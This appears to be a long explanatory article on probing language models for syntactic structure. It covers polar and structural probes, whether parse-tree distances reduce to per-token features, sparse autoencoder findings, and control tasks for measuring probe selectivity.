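The researchers trained polar probes on BERT-large and two larger left-to-right models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, using 11,827 sentences from the English Web Treebank. To evaluate the directions, they calculated the cosines between the edge vectors of 10,000 test relations and summarised them by the AUC, the probability that two relations of the same type have a higher cosine than two relations of different types. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

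| Vectors | AUC for relation type |
|---|---|
| Polar probe | 95% |
| Raw activations, no probe | 80% |
| Structural probe | 74% |
| Polar probe on an untrained model | 50% |

The labelled attachment score (LAS) evaluates the complete tree by measuring the share of links for which the probe finds the right two words, the right head and the right type. All three models did best at layer 16, with scores of 70.2 for BERT-large, 60.6 for Mistral-7B and 62.9 for Llama-2-7B. BERT-large scored highest despite being the smallest, but it is also the only one that uses the words on both sides of each word.

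Adding the angular loss did not lower the UUAS, so the probe's matrix can encode relation types without losing the links between words. In Llama-2-7B, the scores peaked when the probe space had about 128 dimensions, a small fraction of the number in the model's vectors. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues count 37 relation types in Universal Dependencies, so 128 dimensions are enough to give each type a direction perpendicular to all the others.

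In Llama-2-7B, the polar probe's LAS was about 90% higher than the structural probe's. A large gain is expected because only the polar probe was trained on relation types. DepProbe, which was also trained on them, is a better comparison. The researchers say that the polar probe matches it, but DepProbe's average of 60 covers 13 languages, comes from a smaller model and includes punctuation. It is also unclear whether the direction between two words carries type information that the dependent's vector lacks, because no baseline classifier uses the dependent's vector alone.

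The researchers also tested whether the directions stay the same in more complex sentences. They built 100 sentences such as "The book that the boy besides the car reads fascinates my teacher", along with shorter versions, down to "The book fascinates my teacher". In a two-dimensional plot of the probe space, the words of the main clause had almost the same arrangement in every version. This suggests that the polar probe's directions keep their meaning when other clauses separate the words, although the probe makes many mistakes on other controlled sentences.

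Because the polar probe is trained on labels, it can find only structure that linguists have already annotated, as the researchers acknowledge. It pushes all determiners towards one direction because the annotation gives them one label, so it can't reveal the kind of finer division that Chi and colleagues found.

### Why raw activations do so well

The researchers did not expect raw activations to reach an AUC of 80%. They think this probably happens because words of the same part of speech have similar vectors. If every noun's vector contains a "noun" component and every verb's a "verb" component, then subtracting any noun from any verb leaves roughly "verb minus noun", while subtracting an article from a noun leaves roughly "noun minus article". Verb-subject links and noun-article links would then point in different directions even if the model represented no relations.

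This explanation works for relations that join different kinds of words, but parts of speech can't separate subjects from objects, because both usually link a noun to a verb. These two relations distinguish "Dogs chase cats" from "Cats chase dogs". Chi and colleagues found that subjects and objects overlapped without the probe, which fits this account, though they studied another model. An AUC averaged over all relation types can hide the problem. Separate scores for subjects against objects would show more clearly whether a model represents the relation itself.

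The structural probe scored lower than raw activations, probably because the distance loss trains it to get edge lengths right but not to align edges of the same type. This is compatible with the clusters that Chi and colleagues found in the space of a structural probe. t-SNE can show a relation type as several compact groups, as it did for determiners, and the AUC falls if edges in two groups of the same type point in very different directions.

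The 50% score on an untrained model shows that the probe did not learn relation types by itself. The score is still lower than one might expect, because even with random weights the input vector for *the* is the same every time, and a linear map could use it to line up many links between nouns and their articles. Chi and colleagues saw clusters of single words in their random model, which kept the trained input embeddings. A random model with trained embeddings would be a stricter baseline here, because it would show how much of the AUC comes from the words alone, without the context of the sentence.

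### Relations between words of the same kind

Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, applied the polar probe to relations that parts of speech don't help identify. They gave Llama 3.1 8B short descriptions of who does what to whom in a group of people, such as "The pilot follows the teacher. The farmer is helped by the teacher." Others covered the order of numbers, the layout of objects, family trees and metro maps. In the descriptions of people, every node is a noun for a profession, and the links run directly from one person to another. The researchers varied the order of the statements and of the people in each statement, so that position didn't reveal the roles. They then listed the names at the end in a fixed order and probed the vectors there, so that the distance between two names in the text didn't reflect whether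 they were related.

Diego-Simón and colleagues changed the probe to learn the prototypes together with the matrix. They also changed the distance loss to reward only the correct ranking of distances, so squaring the distances makes no difference. At the best layers, around 12 to 15, the rank correlation with the true structure was about 0.8 for distances and between 0.5 and 0.7 for relation types. Both were close to 0 on an untrained model. When they kept the raw activations and learned only the prototypes, the type scores stayed near chance for people, numbers and metro maps. This fits the explanation that raw activations did well on syntax because linked words belong to different classes.

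The results are weaker for larger structures and unfamiliar names. The type score for groups of people fell by more than half when the group grew by only two people. New wordings for the relations lowered the scores modestly. New names for the people or objects lowered them much more, though the scores stayed well above chance. The probe was trained on only 13 names in each domain, so part of what it learned was probably specific to those names.

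Diego-Simón and colleagues also used the prototypes to change the model's answers to questions about the descriptions. Adding a prototype to the vector of the correct answer made that answer more likely, and subtracting it made the answer less likely. The effects were strongest in the middle layers. They changed only the correct answer's vector, so the experiment doesn't show that adding a prototype makes the model treat two unrelated people as related.

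Some relations can't have a fixed direction in a flat space. Suppose the step from any person to their mother is *p* and the step to their father is *q*. A person's mother's father and father's mother would then be at the same point, because *p* + *q* = *q* + *p*, but they are different people. Siblings raise another problem, because the relation holds both ways. If Emily is one step *s* from James and James is one step *s* from Emily, then *s* must be zero. Diego-Simón and colleagues gave siblings no prototype, and for family trees they tested only whether the directions hold among close relatives.

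## Whether tree distances reduce to features of single words

The polar probe gives each relation type one direction, so the object of any verb in any sentence should lie one step along the "object" direction from that verb. This makes "object" look like an ordinary per-token feature, but it doesn't establish that the whole tree is a list of such features. The distance between two words depends only on their two vectors, by definition, and in the ideal case each coordinate of a mapped vector is a yes-or-no feature of its word. Whether those features mean the same thing in every sentence is an open question.

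### Every distance comes from single vectors

Each word's coordinates in the probe space depend only on that word's vector, and the distances are calculated from these coordinates. The same is true of any quantity calculated from two vectors, so this is not evidence that a model stores trees as features of single words.

Each house on a sketch map has two coordinates, and these give the distance between any two houses. But the horizontal coordinate shows how far east a house is only if north is at the top. If each mapmaker turns the paper differently, all the maps can be accurate even though no coordinate has the same meaning from one map to the next.

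### Ancestors as yes-or-no features

In the exact Pythagorean embedding, every word except the root introduces a new direction, which all the words below it share. The coordinate that *apples* introduces is 1 for any word that is *apples* or hangs below it and 0 otherwise, so it is 1 for *apples* and *pears* and 0 for the other four words. *Pears* has two 1s, in the coordinates introduced by *apples* and *pears*, and *milk* has two, in those introduced by *drank* and *milk*.

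The tree distance follows from these features in three steps, writing xᵢ for the position of word *i*:

1. The squared length of xᵢ is the depth of *i*, with one 1 for each word on the path up to the root, not counting the root.
2. The dot product xᵢ · xⱼ counts the coordinates where both words have a 1. These stand for the words, again without the root, that lie on both paths. Their number is the depth of the lowest word on both paths, the lowest shared ancestor.
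3. The squared distance ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² equals ‖xᵢ‖² + ‖xⱼ‖² − 2 xᵢ · xⱼ, so

distance = depthᵢ + depthⱼ − 2 × (depth of the lowest shared ancestor)

For *apples* and *pears*, the lowest shared ancestor is *apples* itself, so the distance is 1 + 2 − 2 = 1. *Pears* and *milk* share only the root, so their distance is 2 + 2 − 0 = 4. The formula can also be explained without vectors. The path between two words goes up from one to their lowest shared ancestor and down to the other, so the formula subtracts that ancestor's depth from the depth of each word.

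Two of the three terms in the distance are depths, which belong to single words. In the example sentence, the shared depth is zero for 13 of the 15 pairs, so adding the two depths gives the right distance for every pair except *apples*-*pears* and *drank*-*milk*. Both of those pairs are edges, however, so a spanning tree built from sums of depths would attach *pears* and *milk* directly to *ate* and recover only three of the five edges. Part of a probe's distance correlation could therefore come from depth alone, which a word's form partly predicts. To recover the edges, the vectors also have to encode which branch a word is on.

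### What the distances leave undetermined

The feature "hangs below *apples*" refers to a word in this sentence. In a sentence without *apples*, the same direction has to mean something else or go unused. Distances put almost no limit on what it means, since they survive any rotation, reflection or shift. One can therefore swap the axes, or exchange the 0s and 1s on any of them. (The depth probe rules out the exchange, because it needs the root at zero, but it allows rotations.)

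If a model chose new axes at random for each sentence, always within the part of the space that *B* keeps, the distance probe would still fit it perfectly. The success of one fixed matrix therefore shows that all sentences use the same subspace for their trees, but not that a direction within that subspace means the same thing in every sentence.

The axes in real models don't seem to be random. Chi, Hewitt and Manning found that edge vectors from a distance probe cluster by relation type, although the probe's training used no relation labels. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* reports an AUC of 74% for relation type in the structural probe's space, where random axes would give about 50%. Word classes probably account for some of this alignment, as they do in raw activations. Still, part of the geometry does carry over between sentences, and the question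 is how much of the tree that part can represent.

### One direction per relation type

If the only directions were those of relation types, each word's position would be the sum of the relations on the path from the root. *Apples* is the object of *ate*, so its position would be "object". *Pears* is a conjunct of *apples* (a further member of a coordination), so it would be at "object + conjunct". *Drank* is a conjunct of *ate*, and *milk* is the object of *drank*, so *milk* would be at "conjunct + object". The order of the steps doesn't affect the sum, so *pears* and *milk* would be at the same point, and their distance would be 0 instead of 4.

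The sum of the duck and capybara vectors is also a case of the general problem that Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) call the "superposition catastrophe" in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*. They argue that the neural networks of the time had no flexible way to bind features together, because their connections are fixed once training ends. Later experiments, such as the one in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, found that language models do link names to their roles, so they must have some mechanism for binding.

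Using one direction per dependency type also fails to separate two dependents of the same type under one head. In "She ate apples, pears and plums", *pears* and *plums* are both conjuncts of *apples*, so they would be at the same point, although they are two edges apart in the parse tree.

The alternative is to give every word its own direction, as in the exact embedding. All the distances are then correct, but no direction has a meaning that carries over to other sentences. It seems the features can't be both reusable and accurate.

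### Splitting each edge between the two codes

A model can use both kinds of direction at once. Suppose each step from a head to its dependent has two perpendicular parts, one along the direction of the relation type and one along a direction unique to the dependent. If each part has half of the step's squared length, every squared distance is the average of the squared distances that the two kinds of direction would give separately.

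| Pairs | Type directions only | Word directions only (exact tree) | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| the five linked pairs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| the five pairs two edges apart | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| *She*–*pears*, *She*–*milk* | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| *apples*–*milk*, *pears*–*drank* | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| *pears*–*milk* | 0 | 4 | 2 |

With type directions alone, the spanning tree links *pears* to *milk* first, so it recovers at most four of the five edges. In the half-and-half code, linked words are 1 apart and all other pairs are 2 or 3 apart, so the spanning tree is correct and the UUAS is 100%. Three of the longer distances shrink, but this does not affect the UUAS.

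This result holds beyond the example. Let *a* be the share of each step's squared length that lies along the word's own direction. Two words that are *d* edges apart are then at a squared distance of at least *a* × *d*, because the type directions can only add to it. For unlinked words *d* is at least 2, so if *a* is more than one half, they are more than 1 apart and the spanning tree is correct for every sentence. At exactly one half, *pears* and *plums* in the longer coordination would be 1 apart and would tie with the true edges. Almost half of each step's squared length could therefore come from reusable relation features without causing any errors in the spanning tree. For many trees the reusable share could be larger. In the example sentence, the spanning tree stays correct as long as *a* is above one quarter.

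In the half-and-half code, two edges of the same type have a cosine of about 0.5 and two edges of different types have a cosine of about 0, so the AUC for relation types would be 100%. The cosine between an edge and the prototype of its own type would be about 0.7, which is enough to identify both the type and the head. A model with this code would get perfect scores on UUAS, AUC and LAS, even though half of each edge has no meaning outside its sentence.

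The distance Spearman correlation reflects the difference, because *milk* now ties with *ate* in the ranking for *pears*. The average over this sentence's six words falls to 0.83. Real models also have correlations around 0.85, but random errors in the vectors could lower them just as easily, so we can tell from the correlation that the long distances are inexact, but not why.

*A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* found that training the polar probe for directions as well as distances left the UUAS unchanged. But it measured the undirected tree only by UUAS, so the result doesn't show that type directions and exact tree distances coexist in the same space. The long distances may have shrunk where paths share relation types.

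In the later experiments on descriptions of people, Diego-Simón and colleagues deliberately avoided such collisions so that they could study structures that type directions can represent exactly. They built each description by placing people on a grid, with one axis for *follows* and one for *helps*, and discarded any step that landed on an occupied point. This ruled out two people in the position of *pears* and *milk*, who would need the same point. Collisions can't be excluded from parse trees in this way because they arise in ordinary sentences.

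### How a network could combine features into relations

The exact code would be reusable if something gave "hangs below this word" the same meaning in every sentence. Wattenberg and Viégas survey three classes of mechanism that neural networks might use to represent relations: binding by matrices, binding by tensor products, and references from one token to another. Each suggests a different way to name the axes.

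In matrix binding, a network records the ordered pair (x, y) in a single vector

r = M₁x + M₂y

where M₁ and M₂ are two fixed matrices. The pair (y, x) gives a different vector, so the order survives. If the matrices are random rotations and the feature directions are nearly perpendicular, one can still check whether *x* has a feature *v* by taking the dot product of *r* with M₁v. Wattenberg and Viégas show that repeating this operation encodes a whole tree. They build each parent's vector from its children's, and nodes in different places get different vectors because the order of multiplying matrices matters.

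The same idea works from the top down and removes the collision between *pears* and *milk*. Give each relation a matrix, and let the step from a head to its dependent be that matrix applied to the step that led to the head. Starting from a fixed vector *u* at the root, the last steps are

- for *pears*: M_conjunct M_object u
- for *milk*: M_object M_conjunct u

Random rotations would make these two vectors different and nearly perpendicular, so the distance between *pears* and *milk* would be about 4, as it should be. Only dependents of the same type under the same head would still have the same vector. Because the matrices are the same for every sentence, each direction would also keep its meaning, and one would always stand for "conjunct of the root's object". But each path from the root would need its own direction, and the 37 relation types of Universal Dependencies allow 37 paths of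 one step, 1,369 of two steps and 50,653 of three. Someone who lists features would see thousands of seemingly unrelated directions, although 37 matrices generate them all.

In tensor binding, the network combines two vectors by multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* treats a sentence as a sum of such products, one for each word and its role, so that "the actor will see the chef" becomes *actor* with subject, *see* with verb, and *chef* with object. For parse trees, each relation could be combined with its level in the tree. *Pears* would then have "object at level 1" and "conjunct at level 2", while *milk* would have "conjunct at level 1" and "object at level 2". These four features differ, so the distance is again 4. Other pairs get the wrong distance. In "The dog chased the cat", the two articles share "article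 at level 2", so they are 2 apart instead of 4. Wattenberg and Viégas note that tensor methods have no obvious counterpart in the architecture of current networks, and that studies looking for them have had mixed results.

References work across tokens. A network could add a pointer to a word's vector, written as

tᵢ + A pⱼ

where *pⱼ* represents position *j* in the text and *A* is a matrix for the relation. The pointer for *pears* would mean "my head is word 3". In a tree built from such pointers, the axes would have the same meaning in every sentence, such as "hangs below word 3". A network could also use identifiers, which are tags that two vectors share if they belong together. The value of a tag can be arbitrary, because all that counts is whether two tags match.

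The table compares these ways of naming the axes. Word positions refer to the full sentence, "She ate apples and pears and drank milk".

| What names an axis | What the vector for *pears* contains | When distances come out too short |
|---|---|---|
| relation type | "object", "conjunct" | two paths contain the same relations, in any order |
| whole path of relations | "root's object", "conjunct of the root's object" | a head has two dependents of the same type |
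| position in the sentence | "below word 3", "below word 5" | never, if there are enough dimensions |
| the word itself | "below *apples*", "below *pears*" | a word occurs twice |
| arbitrary tag | nothing that carries over | never, if there are enough dimensions |

Naming the axes by position is the simplest way to get an exact tree with reusable features. It needs one dimension for each position, so 64 would be enough for most sentences, and the UUAS of Hewitt and Manning's probes leveled off at 64 or 128 dimensions. But if the axes were named by position alone, edge vectors would cluster by position, and they largely cluster by relation type instead. Naming the axes by the word itself would explain why a probe does worse with unfamiliar words, as Diego-Simón and colleagues found with new names. A real model may combine several ways of naming axes.

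### Features plus copying from the head

On one reading of the probes, the tree does consist of per-token features, and the geometry is a by-product of how the model moves them around. If a transformer's attention step adds a transformed copy of the head's vector to the dependent's vector, the result is

(dependent's new vector) = x_dependent + A x_head

which is a form of matrix binding. *Pears* would then be close to *apples* in the probe space because its vector contains part of the vector for *apples*. After another round of copying, a dependent of *pears* would contain traces of both. This matches the exact embedding, in which each word sits at its head's position plus a step of its own.

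To fit the distances that the probe finds, the copying has to run from heads to dependents. If each word instead collected marks from everything below it, *ate* would have six marks and *apples* only two. Their squared distance would be 4 although they are directly linked, and the root would have the longest vector instead of the shortest. Matrix binding that changes the marks as they move could alter these numbers. A model that reads from left to right also can't copy marks from a head that comes after its dependent, as *dog* does in "the dog".

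To copy from the head, the attention step has to find it. Coenen and colleagues tested whether BERT-base's attention contains the information needed to do this. For each ordered pair of words, they collected the attention weights from every attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention step) in every layer and trained linear classifiers on them. One classifier predicted whether two words were linked in the parse tree with 85.8% accuracy, on equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs. Another identified the type of relation, out of 30, with 71.9% accuracy. Some of this accuracy probably comes from attention to neighbouring words, since linked words often stand side by side. Still, the weights contain much of the information that copying would require, and they describe pairs of words rather than single words.

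Copying would take an extra round for each level of the tree unless a layer could copy across several levels at once, so errors should build up with depth. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* found that probes miss more links deep in the tree, and that for links whose head has a depth of 10 they do no better than unmapped activations. Deep links are also rare in the training sentences, so this only weakly supports copying.

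If models do copy, researchers who look for features will find what Wattenberg and Viégas call echo features. Dictionary learning is a method that searches many vectors for a list of common directions. If it is applied to vectors of the form x + Ay, it is likely to find both *v* and *Av* for each feature direction *v*. It would list "plural" and "hangs from a plural" as separate features, with nothing to show that one is a copy of the other. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest looking for a single linear map that turns many features into their echoes. With parse trees, that map would be the relation, and the features would be its inputs and outputs.

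Echoes could also mislead experimenters who try to change a model's behaviour. A probe trained on one kind of token might find the direction *Av*, while the model relies more on *v*. Subtracting *Av* would then have less effect than experimenters would expect from the probe's accuracy.

### Distances as a code of their own

On the other reading, the coordinates have no meaning for single words, and the information exists only in comparisons between words of the same sentence. The clearest case is identifiers, which are tags that mark tokens as belonging together. Wattenberg and Viégas describe work that found a matrix *A* that turns each token vector t into a tag At, so that two tokens belong together if At₁ ≈ At₂. The only structure this work reports is that tokens with closer tags are more likely to belong together. The tags could be different in every sentence, so dictionary learning might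 find no pattern in them. Wattenberg and Viégas call this kind of information "dark matter" because methods that look for meaningful directions would miss it.

They also suggest a link between identifiers and parse trees. Removing the direction of a relation from the probe space might give the two words it joins the same vector, which would then serve as their identifier. In the running example, with type directions only, removing "conjunct" gives *pears* the same vector as *apples*, and *drank* the same vector as *ate*. But it also gives *milk* the same vector as *apples*, since only "object" is left of both. If each word also has its own direction, *milk* and *apples* remain apart, but so do *pears* and *apples*. The suggestion therefore requires a code that the polar probe alone does not establish.

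The model could use a code of distances even if single coordinates have no meaning. Attention uses dot products, and in the exact embedding the dot product of two word vectors is the depth of the words' lowest shared ancestor. An attention head that used the probe's matrix for both words could therefore compute this depth in one step. This is a reason to take the relational reading seriously, but it is not evidence that any attention head does this.

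The two readings are compatible, because a model could copy the head's vector into its dependents, and the copied part could be a tag with no fixed meaning. The disagreement is about how much of each copied part carries over to other sentences.

### What sparse autoencoders have found so far

Researchers usually catalogue features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a long list of directions and rebuilds each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. They have used it and related methods to study grammar, but mostly the grammatical categories of single words.

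Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, tested whether such directions correspond to parts of speech. They recovered the categories well, and not just by memorising words, but no single direction stood for a category. Each category had a compact group of directions, and these groups differed considerably between categories. If even "noun" has no direction of its own, "hangs below *apples*" probably doesn't either. A search for one feature per relation could therefore miss a relation that is there.

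*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on Gemma2-2b that separates high-level features, which capture meaning and context, from low-level ones. The low-level features recovered syntactic labels on their own, although they were trained only to reconstruct what the high-level features left over. *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) used supervised dictionary learning on the word vectors of a small sentence-embedding model. It learned only 64 directions, and several specialised in particular syntactic categories. Both studies support the idea that some grammar is represented as features of single tokens. But a word could have these syntactic labels without any tree, and neither study tested distances between words.

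*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* comes closer to addressing relations. It built sparse autoencoders by hand from its tensor products, with one feature for each combination of a word and a role, such as "actor as subject". There were 159 features, covering 77 occupations in each of two roles and five verbs. Across six models, the hand-built autoencoders accounted for 96% of the variation in the vectors on average, compared with 98% for trained ones. The same vectors therefore fit both a list of features and a rule that combines words with roles, so a list that fits well is not evidence against a rule. The experiment used one vector for each whole sentence and a single sentence pattern, and the paper leaves syntax trees to future work.

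As of October 2026, no published study seems to have split a structural probe's space into sparse features or tested how much of that space carries over between sentences. In 2024, Wattenberg and Viégas proposed applying dictionary learning to differences between word vectors. This could find reusable directions for relations between words without using linguists' labels, including some relations the labels don't cover.

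### Tests that would settle the question

One test is to train a distance probe B on tree distances only, compute the edge vector B(h_head − h_dependent) for many links, and fit a regression that predicts these vectors from properties that exist in every sentence. The properties are the relation type, the relations further up the path, the positions of the two words, and the words themselves. Adding them one at a time and scoring the predictions on new sentences would show what share of the edges' squared length each property explains. If edges contained only type directions, the relation type would explain all of it. With the half-and-half code, the type would explain half. With arbitrary tags, none of the properties would help.

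The part that the regression can't predict could be a tag or just noise, and we can use the parse tree to tell which. If the unexplained part of the step from *ate* to *apples* is a tag, it should reappear in the position of *pears* relative to *ate*, because *pears* is below *apples* in the tree, but not in the position of *milk*. Noise in the vector for *apples* would not reappear in either. This check doesn't require knowing what the tag means.

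A comparison of two sentences gives a more direct test of collisions. In "She ate apples and pears and returned Monday", *pears* and *Monday* are four edges apart, just like *pears* and *milk* in the original sentence, and both pairs stand at the same places in their sentences. But *Monday* is a time expression and not an object, so the two paths no longer contain the same relations. The codes predict these distances:

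| Code | *pears*–*milk* | *pears*–*Monday* |
|---|---|---|
| type directions only | 0 | 2 |
| half and half | 2 | 3 |
| word directions only | 4 | 4 |

*Pears* and *milk* are both food, which could also bring them closer, so the comparison would need many sentence pairs with varied nouns.

Researchers could also use a regression or a polar probe to find the type directions, delete them from the probe space, and measure the tree again. In the half-and-half code, deleting them leaves every distance at exactly half the tree distance, so the distance correlation for the example would rise from 0.83 to 1. If the tree depended on the type directions, the correlation would fall. Keeping only the type directions should lower the correlation in the first case and raise it in the second.

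Sparse autoencoders allow a similar test without labels. An autoencoder writes a word's vector as a sum of features, a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ and so on, plus an error that it fails to rebuild. The probe's matrix is linear, so the difference between two mapped words is

Σₖ (aₖ,ᵢ − aₖ,ⱼ) Bvₖ + B(errorᵢ − errorⱼ)

One could compute tree scores from the features and from the errors separately. If the features alone give good trees, one could check which features matter and whether each can be interpreted from single words. If the trees come mainly from the errors, the features do not capture them. A trained autoencoder with many features might still recover the distances through thousands of narrow directions such as "conjunct of the root's object". The regression would then be needed to test whether a few matrices generate these directions.

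## Control tasks and what a probe's score can be credited to

All of these tests assume that the trees a probe finds come from the model's vectors, but the probe is also trained on parsed sentences and could learn some grammar from them. The probes that Chen and colleagues combined with a recurrent network learned some grammar this way on ELMo's layer 0. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed measuring how much a probe can learn by itself by training it on a second task with random answers.

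### A random answer for every word type

A word type is a distinct word, such as *ate*, however many times it occurs. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang assigned each word type one of 45 tags at random, with common tags more likely. If *ate* was assigned "adverb", every *ate* in the training and test sentences counted as an adverb. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags. The probe has to recognise the word type from the vector and remember its tag, so it can only guess the tags of words that didn't occur in training.

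The control task for dependency edges needs a different rule because the answer is the position of a word's head, and sentences vary in length. It randomly assigns each word type one of three behaviours: attaching to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on ELMo's first contextual layer with Penn Treebank sentences. Their linear probe multiplies a word's vector by a matrix with one row per tag and picks the tag with the highest score. For edges, the bilinear probe scores word *j* as a possible head of word *i* with hⱼᵀAhᵢ. The multilayer probes add one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units, each followed by a non-linear step.

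| Task | Probe | Accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity | Selectivity with dropout | Selectivity, hand-picked settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 29.8 | 33.0 |
| Part of speech | one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 16.6 |
| Part of speech | two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 15.4 |
| Edges | bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 | 16.7 | 7.9 |
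| Edges | one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 6.2 |
| Edges | two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 3.0 |

On parts of speech, the multilayer probes beat the linear probe by only 0.1 points, and they also get over 92% of the random tags right, so their advantage could come from memorizing words better. On edges their advantage is larger, at 3 to 5 points, and Hewitt and Liang accept that a bilinear probe may be unable to extract some information about trees.

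A control accuracy of 82.4% shows how much the probe can memorise when the task requires it. The vectors may make memorising unnecessary on the real task, so we can't conclude that 82.4 points of the probe's real score came from memorising.

### Making a probe more selective

Hewitt and Liang tried six ways of restricting their probes, and narrowing the hidden layers was the most reliable. With hidden layers of about 10 units, the part-of-speech probes lost 0.1 points of accuracy and became about four times as selective. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, also worked, but only at certain strengths. Training on fewer sentences helped the part-of-speech probes but badly hurt accuracy on edges.

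Dropout, which sets random entries to zero during training, was the most popular restriction at the time. It made the multilayer probes slightly less selective on parts of speech. The bilinear probe was an exception, since dropout raised its selectivity to 16.7, more than the hand-picked weight decay did. (The paper's text gives 16.7 as the figure without any restriction, but its table gives 6.6.)

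Selectivity can also change how we compare layers. The linear probe tags parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second (97.2 against 96.6), but its selectivity is higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify words more easily from the first layer and uses their identities to guess their tags. They describe the second layer as more selective for every probe, but in their table it is slightly less selective for the bilinear edge probe (6.2 against 6.7). Researchers still use selectivity for tagging, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

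### Why random answers don't make a tree

A control task is easy to build for the depth probe. The depth loss scores each word separately, so one could give each word type a random depth and train the probe to match it. The distance probe is harder because it needs a number for each pair of words, and those numbers have to be consistent with one another.

Suppose a control task assigned a random distance to each pair of word types and gave 1 for *She* and *ate*, 1 for *ate* and *apples*, and 5 for *She* and *apples*. No placement of the three words fits, because two steps of length 1 reach a squared distance of at most 4. In a tree, the distances among any three words must also add up to an even number, because the paths between them cover each edge they use exactly twice. If odd and even distances are equally likely, the 15 random distances among six words meet this condition for every three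 words in only 1 of 1,024 draws on average. A probe would fail this control because the targets are impossible, which would make its selectivity look excellent.

A control task can assign random answers to pairs of words when the answers are labels. In *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022), Arps, Samih and colleagues trained a linear classifier on RoBERTa to name the type of the smallest phrase that contains two given words, such as a noun phrase. Their control gave each pair of word types a random label. The classifier scored 84.4%, with a selectivity of 59.9. Another classifier, which marked whether a word begins, continues or ends a phrase, scored 95.9% but had a selectivity of only 16.9. Its control used one label per word type. Arps and colleagues point out that the control for pairs is harder because there are far more pairs of types than types. Much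 of the gap in selectivity therefore comes from the difference between the controls, and selectivities from different tasks aren't comparable.

Hewitt and Liang's control for edges doesn't give a tree either, as they say themselves. Any word inside the sentence that draws "attach to itself" is cut off, because other words attach only to the first or last word. In a sentence of *n* different words, the result is a tree only if all the *n* − 2 inner words avoid that behaviour and the first and last words are linked to each other. The probability is

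(2/3)ⁿ⁻² × 5/9

which is 11% for six words and about 1 in 2,700 for twenty. This doesn't matter for their probes, which choose each head separately, but it leaves a distance probe without targets.

### Controls that do give a tree

A small change repairs the edge control. Always link the first word to the last, and toss a coin for each word type to decide whether it attaches to the first word or the last. If *apples* and *drank* draw "first" while *ate* and *pears* draw "last", the example sentence has this tree:

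```
She
├── apples
├── drank
└── milk
    ├── ate
    └── pears
```

All the distances are now tree distances, with *apples* 2 away from *drank* and 3 away from *ate*. A probe would have to memorise the coin toss for each word type to do well on new sentences. A probe that learned the general pattern but none of the tosses would still get about half the links right, so the control score would have to be compared with that level.

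A simpler control draws a new random tree for each sentence. Every target is a valid tree, but no rule carries over from one sentence to another, so a probe can fit the targets only by memorising the training sentences. Another control gives each sentence the real tree of a different sentence of the same length. This preserves the typical shapes of English trees, including the tendency of neighbouring words to be linked, but the links are unrelated to the words.

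| Control for the distance probe | Do the targets form a tree? | What a probe could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| random distance for each pair of word types | almost never | which pairs of words go together |
| each word attaches to itself, the first or the last word | rarely | one behaviour per word type |
| first and last word linked, a coin toss for the rest | always | one coin toss per word type |
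| a new random tree for each sentence | always | single training sentences |
| the tree of another sentence of the same length | always | which positions tend to be linked |

The choice of control trees greatly affects selectivity. Exchanging trees between sentences of equal length leaves the chain baseline's UUAS unchanged, at 48.9 on the Penn Treebank. If a probe did at least as well as the chain on exchanged trees, BERT-large's selectivity would be at most 82.5 − 48.9 = 33.6. On uniformly random trees, any given pair of words in a 20-word sentence is linked with probability 2/20, so a probe's expected UUAS on new sentences would be about 10, and selectivity would be above 70. Both selectivities are valid, but they rule out different explanations of the probe's score.

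### Random trees in BERT-large

Researchers seem to have tried only one of these designs, the random trees, on structural probes. *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* reports this test on BERT-large, for both the standard probe and the version that separates rotation from scaling. The table gives each probe's highest Spearman correlation across layers. The random-tree scores come from the training sentences, where memorising would show up, and the others come from new sentences.

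| Target | Standard probe | Rotation and scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency tree, distance | 0.843 | 0.842 |
| Random tree, distance | 0.242 | 0.220 |
| Dependency tree, depth | 0.856 | 0.858 |
| Random tree, depth | 0.206 | 0.136 |

The probes memorised little, even though they had up to a million weights and were scored on sentences they had already seen. The researchers suggest that the random-tree score is higher for distance than for depth because the probes learned some basic properties of trees, such as that two neighbours of the same word are two edges apart. But these properties don't determine which words are neighbours, so they can't by themselves explain the positive correlation with a random tree. Either the probes memorised something, or the random trees had some regularity, such as early words tending to be near the root.

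The same paper shows signs of the second possibility. When the researchers trained one rotation for all their tasks at layer 16, the random-tree distances used 262 of the 1,024 axes. These included 50 of the 70 axes used for distances between word positions, compared with about 18 expected by chance. They also included 30 of the 126 axes used for dependency distance, which is what chance predicts.

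The researchers also forced the probes to use fewer axes. Under the strongest penalty, the depth probe kept one axis and still reached a correlation of 0.822 with depth in the dependency tree, while its score on random trees fell from 0.128 to 0.010. The square of a single number read from a word's vector therefore ranks words by depth nearly as well as the full probe. This makes depth close to a per-token feature, although a word's form already predicts part of its depth. Restricting the distance probe reduced its correlation more, from 0.842 to 0.746 with 14 axes.

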